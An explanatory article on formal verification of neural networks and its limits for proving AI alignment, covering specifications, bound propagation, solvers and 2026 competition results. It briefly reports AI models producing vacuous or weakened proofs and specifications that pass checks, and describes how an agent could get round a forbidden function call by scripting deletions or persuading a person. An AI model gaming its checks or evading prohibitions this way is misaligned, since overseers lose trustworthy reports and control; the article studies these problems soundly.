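# Formal verification methods for AI alignment guarantees

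## What does it mean to prove something about an AI system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Engineers first applied it to hardware and to conventional software, such as compilers and control code, where one rare fault can have serious consequences. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks and other systems that learn from data. Some hope it can also help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Testing can show that a model behaved well in the situations somebody tried, whereas a proof would cover every situation of a stated kind, including those nobody thought to try.

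### Testing and proof

A sorting program takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. If someone tests it on ten thousand lists and every result is correct, they know it works on those lists and have some reason to expect it to work on similar ones. A proof is based on the code instead. Suppose the program takes one number at a time and inserts it at the right place among the numbers it has already sorted. An empty result is in order, and each insertion keeps it in order, so the final result is in order for any list. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) starts from this contrast and asks whether anyone could know that an AI system is aligned in the way people know that a sorting algorithm works.

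Testing can miss faults for years, even in a sorting program. Tim Peters wrote TimSort for Python in 2002, and it later became the default in Java and Android, on billions of devices. In 2013 a research group tried to prove it correct and failed because the program was wrong. As de Gouw and de Boer recount, TimSort divides a list into ordered stretches called runs and stores their lengths in a small block of memory. The block is big enough only if each run is longer than the next two combined. The code checked this condition only for the last three runs, wrongly assuming that it would then hold for all of them. The group built a list with many short runs, whose lengths overfilled the block and crashed the program.

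De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) proved in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* that the repaired version, which checks four runs, always finishes and never raises an exception. A program that returned every list unsorted could also meet those two conditions, so the exact wording of the property matters. Even "the output is in order" is too weak, since a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The property must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A mathematical statement of the property a system must have is called a specification.

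Testing amounts to proof only when the number of possible inputs is finite and the tester tries them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. This rarely helps with AI. Even for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, tiny by current standards, there are about 10^1888 possible inputs if each pixel has 256 shades. Language models accept far more varied input, and people search for inputs that expose their weaknesses. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

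### The verification problem

Most of the field works on one question, in many versions. Does the following statement hold?

*For all x in D, φ(x, f(x)).*

Here f is the system, which turns an input x into an output f(x). The domain D is the set of inputs in question. The specification φ (phi) is a condition that an input and its output together either meet or fail.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has an example small enough to check by eye. The system returns its input unchanged, so f(x) = x. D contains the numbers within 0.1 of 1, and φ requires the output to be at least 1. The statement that φ holds for every input in D is false, and one counterexample is enough to refute it: x = 0.99 lies in D and gives 0.99. If φ required only an output of at least 0.9, the statement would be provable in one line, because every number in D is at least 0.9 and f changes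 none of them. The original condition also holds if D shrinks to the numbers from 1 to 1.1. A proof therefore means little until one knows which D it covers. D may be the full domain, which is every input the system could ever receive, or a bounded domain, which is a stated, limited set.

A more serious example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A neural network version of it is the oldest benchmark in the field. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes five measurements, including the distance between the two aircraft and their angles and speeds, and picks one of five pieces of advice. The software's designers specified nine properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For this property, D is a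 set of ranges for the five measurements, and φ rules out that advice.

For image classifiers, the usual specification is robustness. The input set D contains every image that differs from a given picture by at most a small amount ε, and the property φ requires the classifier to give all of them the same label. Researchers have not agreed on a property φ that defines an aligned system.

### What a neural network is

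A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum z through a simple function. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the output of a ReLU layer as max(0, Wv + b), where W is the layer's weights, b is its biases, and v is the previous layer's values.

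A network with one input x and two hidden units might compute

*h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.*

For x = −0.6, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 0.6, and the output y is 0.6. The network computes the absolute value of x. A reader can see what the weights are for because a person chose them. In practice, a training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a collection of examples. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 such parameters each, and the largest network in the field's main competition has 138 million.

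A written program usually has a designer's reasoning behind it, which a verifier can check. Peters had a mistaken reason for thinking that TimSort's block of memory would suffice, and the provers found the bug by writing that reason down and checking it. By contrast, no one wrote down the rule that a trained network's weights follow, so a verifier has to build its argument from the arithmetic alone. The training examples don't supply a specification either. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that robustness is a claim about inputs outside the data set, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone.

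### Soundness, completeness and tractability

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and either certifies that the system meets the specification, reports that it doesn't, or returns "unknown".

- Soundness: the verifier never certifies a system that violates the specification.
- Completeness: the verifier certifies every system that meets the specification. (Liu and colleagues ask for slightly more, namely that it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none.)
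- Tractability: the verifier finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. If the time grows with the square of the size, for instance, a network twice as large takes four times as long. Exponential time can double with every unit added.

Soundness, completeness or speed alone is not useful. A verifier that refuses every certificate is fast, and it is sound because it never certifies a bad system, but it is useless. A verifier that grants every certificate is just as fast, and it is complete because it never refuses a good system. In Agarwal's toy example, a system must produce the right output on at least 95% of inputs, and this second verifier passes one that does so on only 1%. A verifier that tries all 10^1888 small images one by one is sound and complete, but it will never finish.

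Like the "yes" verifier, some serious tools can declare a false property true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a program which searches for counterexamples, and answers "true" when it finds none, is complete but unsound. It will answer "true" whenever no counterexample exists, but it may also do so when it has missed one. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and then refines the most promising ones, works in roughly this way, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), who organised the field's annual competition, counted 55 incorrect results against SobolBox under a strict rule for accepting counterexamples and 437 under a looser one.

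Tractability can also mean, more loosely, that the verifier finishes in an acceptable time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a measurement of this for six image classifiers trained to make their robustness easier to prove. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on 10,000 robustness questions per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, about 5%, and on 14% for the classifier with the most timeouts. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties for every system when the domain is unlimited.

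### The verdict "unknown"

A verifier that always returns "no" does not distinguish between two cases. In the first, a counterexample exists, so the system violates the specification. In the second, the verifier has failed to find a proof, and the verdict should be "unknown."

The two-unit network above shows how a verifier can fail to settle a true property. Let D be all x from −1 to 1, and let φ require y to be at most 1.5. The property holds, since y never exceeds 1. A quick verifier that computes only the range of each unit finds that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove φ, because it ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never large at the same time. The verifier has no counterexample either. If φ had required y to be at most 3, the same calculation would have proved it.

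When a sound verifier certifies a property, the certificate is reliable even if the verifier returns "unknown" in other cases. For those cases, an engineer can try a slower method, a smaller domain or a different network. In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong verdict loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

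Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal verifier of this kind, SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are not enough for a proof. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, on a machine without a graphics processor. Of those, 544 were proofs and the rest were counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, which keeps splitting a hard problem into easier ones, settled 3,164.

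### Certificates and the trusted base

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. It would be better to be able to check a verifier's results independently. A refutation is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample and look at the output. A positive verdict needs a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the specification holds over the stated domain. The strictest form of certificate is a formal proof, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes as a mathematical object that an independent program can check. The checker only has to follow the proof's steps, so it can be much simpler than the verifier that found them.

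Proofs about networks tend to be long, partly because verifiers store many intermediate results that turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing them that shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average. The competition does not yet require proofs for positive verdicts, though its organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

A checked proof establishes the intended claim about a system only if the trusted base is correct: the specification, the model of the system, the proof checker and the hardware. If the specification mistakenly requires inputs to be both above 1 and below 0, then D is empty, and any claim about all x in D is true whatever the system does. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, warns that a proof of such a misstated theorem passes the checker but establishes nothing.

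The mathematical model of the system can be wrong as well. Szász and colleagues stress that verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds, and its results depend on the order in which the machine adds numbers. A proof about the idealized network may therefore not hold for the deployed one. Kaulen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when the same input gave different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample valid on one machine could fail on another.

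The standard remedy for errors in the checker is to keep it small. Lean, a programming language also used to write machine-checked proofs, relies on a small core program called the kernel. Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that could let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Another approach is to verify the verifier itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for one component of a neural network verifier, the part that divides up the input domain.

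A recent example from ordinary software shows where faults can remain after a successful proof. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*). A post on kirancodes.me then described two faults outside the code that the proofs covered. The part that reads archive files, which had no theorems about it, passed an unchecked size from the file straight to the memory allocator. The other fault was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct.

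### Where researchers try to put the proof

Most work so far tries to prove that the network itself meets a specification on every input in some region, such as the ranges of measurements for ACAS Xu. Other researchers look for the internal mechanism behind a behaviour and try to prove something about that. *BlockCert* (2025), for example, attaches certificates to mechanisms extracted from a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about the effects of a system's actions, which requires a world model, a mathematical description of how those actions affect the system's surroundings. One can also verify only the software around the network, such as the code that decides which of a model's requested actions go ahead.

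## What would have to be specified before alignment could be proved?

All of these approaches need a specification before a proof can begin. An engineer can specify some properties in one line, but nobody knows how to specify others, including most of what people mean by alignment.

### From stable labels to human intentions

One of the easiest properties to formalise is the robustness of an image classifier. For a picture x₀ and a small number ε, the specification is

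*For all x that differ from x₀ by at most ε at every pixel, label(f(x)) = label(f(x₀)).*

A computer can calculate everything in this statement. But the statement doesn't require the label to be right, so a classifier that calls every picture a cat satisfies it. It also covers only changes of up to ε in each pixel. Rotating a photograph by two degrees makes little difference to a human viewer, but it can change many pixels by more than ε.

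A speed limit for a controller needs a statement about time. Engineers often use signal temporal logic, in which G means "at every moment" of a stated interval and F means "at some moment" of it. For a ten-minute journey with a limit of 30 metres per second, they could write

*G[0, 600] (v ≤ 30).*

A vehicle that never moves meets this specification, so the specification also needs a goal, such as *F[0, 600] (distance to destination < 1)*. It must also define v. If v is the speedometer reading, the proof depends on the speedometer being right. If v is the true speed, the proof requires a model of the engine, the brakes and the road.

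Some AI agents act by calling software functions, and a developer may want to forbid one of them:

*For every run and every step t, call(t) ≠ delete_database.*

A specification that forbids an agent from calling a file-deletion function is easy to check against a log of the agent's calls, and software outside the model could block the call. But the specification covers only that function, and its purpose is to keep the files from being deleted. The agent could still write a script that deletes them one by one, or persuade a person to delete them, without ever making the forbidden call.

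Specifying that an assistant does not deceive is much harder. One might start with "the assistant never asserts a statement that it believes to be false", and perhaps add a condition about intending to mislead. Someone would then have to define "believes" in terms of the numbers inside the network, because a lie and an honest mistake can produce the same output. A researcher could instead require every answer to agree with a reference list of facts, but that would treat honest mistakes as deception and miss an assistant that misleads by choosing which true things to mention.

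The hardest property to specify is that a system pursues what people intend. A specification would need a function that takes a system and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect alignment. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) calls this function A*. Nobody has proposed a definition of A* that others accept.

### The missing target

Agarwal compares alignment with safety engineering. To approve a medical device or an aircraft controller, engineers define the behaviour they want, measure how far the system departs from it, and accept the system if the error is below a threshold justified by the consequences of failure. Alignment has no agreed target, so error can't be measured, and a claim that a system is "99% aligned" has no meaning. Developers instead optimise substitutes such as human ratings, written principles, refusal policies and benchmark scores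 because they can measure them, but nobody has proved that any of these approximates the real objective.

A substitute can differ from the objective without anyone noticing during training. Agarwal cites an experiment with the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agents learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

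Agarwal also holds that the gap is permanent, because human values and intentions "resist complete formalization", but doesn't prove this. The paper's theorems assume that a target exists and concern whether anyone could verify alignment with it.

Ordinary software also lacks a formal target in this sense. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], they may want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and no proof can settle which. People trust the specification of sorting because they agree on what sorting is and can write it down in two lines. Alignment is far harder to agree on and to write down, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

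Much can also be specified without A*. A prohibition has the form

*For all x in D, f(x) is not in X,*

where X is a set of forbidden outputs. Its author needs a definition of X and a reason to think that X is always unacceptable, but no theory of human values. People with very different ethics can agree that an agent that books hospital appointments must never delete patient records. A violation would show that the agent is misaligned, and a proof would rule out one way of being misaligned. Agarwal accepts partial guarantees of this kind if developers state what they leave out. But the paper also maintains that, without a target, nobody can know whether better scores on a substitute are progress. That is too strong where the substitute is something any aligned system must do. An agent that no longer deletes records has improved in that respect.

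Many prohibitions need exceptions. A rule against deleting records, for example, may conflict with a hospital's legal duty to delete a record on request, and the specification must then define a valid request. An agent that does nothing also obeys every prohibition. To exclude it, the developer has to require useful behaviour, which is hard to define for much the same reasons as alignment.

### Proofs of almost nothing

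Sorting has its own version of the agent that does nothing, the program that always returns the empty list. It meets a specification that requires only that the output r be in order:

*For all positions i < j in r, r[i] ≤ r[j].*

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Given [3, 1, 3], the program returns [], which has no pair of elements that could be out of order, so a verifier would be right to certify the program.

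If r must also have the same length as the input, a program can still return [0, 0, 0]. If r must contain the same values as well, the program can return [1, 1, 3] instead of the correct answer, [1, 3, 3]. Requiring each value to occur as many times in r as in the input rules out every answer except [1, 3, 3].

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) classifies specifications by A(x), the set of outputs allowed for a valid input x. A specification is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every valid x, and weak if it has more than one for some valid x. A sorting specification that requires only order is weak, since it allows infinitely many outputs for [3, 1, 3]. A specification is vacuous if no input is valid, though people often use the word more loosely, for a proof of a property that requires almost nothing.

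AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean have produced vacuous statements. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of such translations. The system was given a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. Its translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement applies to no x and Lean can prove it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove.

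Weak specifications also occur in software that experts verified by hand. IronFleet is a distributed system written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Silva and colleagues recount that researchers disabled the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines what "verified" means when a language model writes the code. In Dafny, programmers state what code must achieve in "ensures" clauses, which the verifier then tries to prove. The researchers reproduced a 2025 pipeline in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it ten times with Claude Opus 4.7 on each of 1,447 short programming problems. For each program the verifier accepted, they checked whether it had any ensures clause, and whether a clause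 referred to a definition in the separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verifier accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those, a clause that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no ensures clause. For these, the verifier checked such things as whether the program finishes, but nothing general about its result. Most of the HumanEval programs were probably still correct, since 92.6% of attempts passed the benchmark's original tests, but the proofs added little to that evidence.

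The last row of the table is harder to interpret because a meaningful clause that a model writes directly into the code fails this check, while a clause that refers to an always-true definition passes it. Vempaty and colleagues therefore don't treat a failure as proof that a specification is vacuous. They think the low figures may be due to the prompt, whose example program has no ensures clause.

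They also studied VCG, a pipeline built by Emergence AI. An audit before its launch found that about 27% of the components the verifier accepted did not refer to their specification. VCG now rejects such components. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust programming problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another set. Wrong specifications could explain these failures, but so could faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the study does not separate these causes.

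VCG's verified Python programs passed tests 14 to 16 percentage points less often than code that the same model wrote from a single prompt, according to *VCG*, Emergence AI's post about the system. The company mainly blames specifications that did not match the problem, though it suspects that the model had also memorised some of the answers.

### Checking the specification

One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and check whether verification fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that makes small changes to a Dafny program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and verifies it again. The paper's opening example is a program that lists the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. With a few lines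 deleted, the program always returns an empty list and still verifies. According to Lahiri, expert reviewers had rated a specification with this fault as strong.

Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 programs. They examined 284 of the changes that the verifier had missed and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Someone has to examine the missed changes by hand because some changes don't affect what a program computes.

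DafnyCert avoids this problem by requiring more evidence. To show that a specification is weak, it must find an altered program that still verifies and an input for which it and the original give different outputs. To show that a specification is strong, it must get the verifier to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input return the same output. Silva and colleagues applied it to 3,910 pieces of code from two public collections and settled 91% of them automatically. After settling the rest, they had found 3,323 weak specifications and 587 strong ones. In one sample, the tool could show 404 specifications to be weak. Even the crudest change, replacing the whole program with one that returns a default value such as zero or an empty list, was enough for 73% of these.

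A specification can allow exactly one output for each input and still be wrong, as when it requires a list to be sorted in descending order but the user wanted ascending order. Many safety properties are also weak on purpose. A ban on calling delete_database should leave an agent free to do thousands of other things, and a question can have many good answers. Two programs that satisfy such a property can behave differently without this indicating a flaw in the specification, so the tester has to supply examples of behaviour that the specification should exclude.

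The benchmark *VeriContest* (2026) includes a tool for testing specifications, Post2Exe, which turns a specification into a runnable program and checks whether it accepts wrong outputs. Post2Exe found that one of the benchmark's own specifications, for a task whose answer is a pair of positions in a list, accepted the invalid answer [−9, −8]. Vempaty and colleagues ran the benchmark's full set of checks, including Post2Exe, on 1,316 VCG programs that had a complete proof and had passed their tests, and only 535 passed the full set.

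Language models can also review specifications, but they miss many faults. In an experiment in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed specifications it had written itself and accepted 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong.

People make mistakes of the same kind. In one of the collections that Silva and colleagues used, human annotators had labelled 185 specifications as strong, but 19 of those were weak. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested human review directly. They showed 62 people, some of them experienced in formal methods, a simple grid game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it.

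In a 2023 experiment, participants judging whether formal specifications were valid were right 45% of the time on average. They did better on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) measured 65% accuracy in a follow-up, *STL*, and giving participants feedback on their answers did not significantly improve it. The formulas in the 2023 experiment had at most 49 symbols, and a specification of honesty would surely be longer.

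Elicitation tools let people specify what they want by judging examples instead of writing formulas. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs that give different outputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-generated code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

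That is a large effect, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems, where a developer can see at once whether an answer is right. It is less clear how the method would work for a property such as honesty. A user who believes a misleading answer will approve it, and the tool would then record it as an example of what the user wants.

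## How can a neural network be checked on every input in a region?

Someone must first write a specification that a computer can evaluate, such as a range of inputs and a limit on the output. Trying every input is rarely feasible, so verifiers process the whole region at once and compute a set that is certain to contain every output. If every value in that set meets the specification, so does every output.

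### Interval bounds

Bound propagation means computing guaranteed ranges for each layer's values, from the input region through to the output. Its simplest form uses intervals, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show how it works:

*h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), f(x) = h₁ − h₂.*

Let D be the interval [0, 1] and let the property be f(x) ≥ −0.1. A person can check this by hand in two cases. Up to x = 0.5, h₂ is zero and f(x) = x. Above 0.5, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The outputs therefore fill the range [0, 0.5], and the property holds with a margin of 0.1.

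An interval verifier goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Since x lies in [0, 1], so does h₁.
2. The sum x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.5].
3. The lowest possible h₁ − h₂ is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The result is [−0.5, 1]. Its lower end is below −0.1, so the verdict is "unknown".

The bounds are sound because the interval at each step contains every value the unit can take. They are loose, as in the absolute-value network from the first section, because the figure −0.5 combines h₁ = 0, which happens only at x = 0, with h₂ = 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. In a larger network, the verifier computes the lower bound of a unit's sum by multiplying each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound. This takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times, but each layer starts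 from ranges that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow with depth.

Splitting the region D in half gives bounds tight enough to prove the property. On [0, 0.5], h₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and h₂ is zero, so f lies in [0, 0.5]. On [0.5, 1], h₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], so f lies in [0, 1]. Both lower bounds are 0 and the halves cover D, so the property holds for every x in D. The upper bound on the right half is still twice the true value, but the property doesn't depend on it.

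### Linear bounds

The CROWN family of methods keeps more information about each unit than two constant bounds. It computes two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the unit's value and one that never falls below it.

In the example, h₁ = x exactly, because x is never negative on [0, 1]. The graph of h₂ is flat up to 0.5 and then rises to 0.5 at x = 1. It never goes above the straight line between its endpoints, so h₂ ≤ 0.5x. Therefore

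*f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0,*

which proves the property without any splitting. The calculation succeeds because both terms contain x and partly cancel. The same method settles the absolute-value network, for which intervals could not prove that y ≤ 1.5. There h₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5x and h₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, so y ≤ 1.

For any unit whose sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the two lines are

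*max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) and max(0, z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1.*

In the example, the choice of α affects the upper bound, which is f(x) ≤ 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than with intervals, and with α = 1 it is 0.5, the true maximum. The version called α-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, though a bad choice makes the bound looser.

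Linear bounds can also be too loose. If D grows to [−1, 1], f(x) is still never negative, but now both units switch on somewhere inside the region. The lines are h₁ ≥ αx and h₂ ≤ 0.25x + 0.25, which give

*f(x) ≥ (α − 0.25)x − 0.25.*

The best choice, α = 0.25, leaves a lower bound of −0.25, and the verdict is again "unknown".

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats the splitting step until it has proved the property on every region or found a counterexample. The verifier computes bounds for a region and discards the region if they prove the property. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the region and does the same for each part. On [−1, 1], one split at x = 0 is enough. To the left of 0 both units are zero, so f is zero, and to the right the earlier argument gives f(x) ≥ 0.5x.

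A poor choice of split can add a lot of computation. For example, the property f(x) ≤ 0.5 is true on [0, 1], but on a piece of [0.5, 1] with width w, intervals give an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so cutting the interval into smaller pieces never proves it. Proving f(x) ≤ 0.6 takes five pieces of [0.5, 1], and proving f(x) ≤ 0.501 takes 500. A verifier can instead split on a unit, with one case for x − 0.5 ≤ 0 and another for x − 0.5 ≥ 0. If it also keeps the linear expressions, the second case simplifies to f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

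Splitting inputs also becomes impractical as their number grows. Halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but far too many to check for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

Splitting on units makes the method complete for ReLU networks. When a case fixes every unit as "on" (passing its sum through) or "off" (returning zero), the network is a linear function on that part of the region, and linear programming can find its exact minimum. However, the number of cases may double with every unit. α,β-CROWN reduces the work by building the conditions of each split into its linear bounds, so that a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

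The competition results suggest how much splitting adds. The minimal verifier SuperSimple stops after computing α-CROWN bounds, while α,β-CROWN also uses splitting. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On ACAS Xu, they proved 54 and 139. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, they proved 0 and 127, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify.

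### Exact encodings

Another approach describes the network exactly, as a list of constraints, and gives it to a general-purpose solver. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. A ReLU with sum z and output h becomes

*(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).*

The verifier adds the input limits and the negation of the property as constraints, so any solution is a counterexample. For the two-unit network, the solver looks for an x in [0, 1] where h₁ − h₂ < −0.1. If x ≤ 0.5, then h₁ − h₂ = x, so x would have to be below −0.1, which the input limits exclude. If x ≥ 0.5, then h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, which is not below −0.1. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds on all of [0, 1].

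A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit whose sum lies between l and u, the encoding uses a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

*h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).*

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the exact encoding relaxes to linear bounds that allow exactly the values of h up to the slanted line that CROWN uses. Mixed-integer solvers typically start with this relaxed problem and then branch on a.

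A network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of on and off, though some never occur. In the two-unit network, h₂ cannot be on while h₁ is off, which leaves three of the four combinations. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, so a solver has to rule out most combinations without checking them one by one. If a unit's sum cannot change sign within the region, the solver doesn't have to consider both cases for that unit, which is why α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds before it calls a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. When a set of on/off choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, records a rule against that set and skips every later case that contains it. These savings depend on the network, and since the general problem is NP-complete, nobody expects them to work every time.

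### Training for verifiability

How hard a proof is depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Consider

*g(x) = 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − x).*

On [0, 1] this is the same function as f, but interval arithmetic gives its range exactly. The sum 0.5 − x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the unit's output and g both lie in [0, 0.5]. Relusplitter, a program that generates test problems for verifiers, instead makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which more units can switch on or off within the region.

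Certified training is meant to produce weights that are easy to verify. It reduces an upper bound on the error over a small region around each training example, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the example itself. In the interval version, the program computes a lower bound on the correct class's score in that region and an upper bound on every other class's score, then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced those scores. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, but it also restricts the functions the network can learn, which lowers accuracy.

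The six image classifiers that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition show the size of the effect. He used MTL-IBP, which combines the interval error with the error on inputs found by an attack. He trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. It classified 85.4% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 60.3%. When he trained the same architecture for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.7% and 34.6%. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way score well above 90% on CIFAR-10, but Ladner and colleagues give no result for ordinary training of these architectures, so the exact loss of accuracy is uncertain.

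A certified score also depends on the verifier's time limit. For changes of up to 2/255, a narrower network was less accurate than the wide one (83.5%) but had a higher certified score (66.0%). But the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the questions about the wide network and only 6.6% of those about the narrow one. That difference is larger than the gap in certified scores, so the wide network may be just as robust.

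### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew between 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. Each benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. The table shows the results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, on six of the benchmarks. The last three columns give numbers of problems.

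| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit | Total | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |
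| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 |

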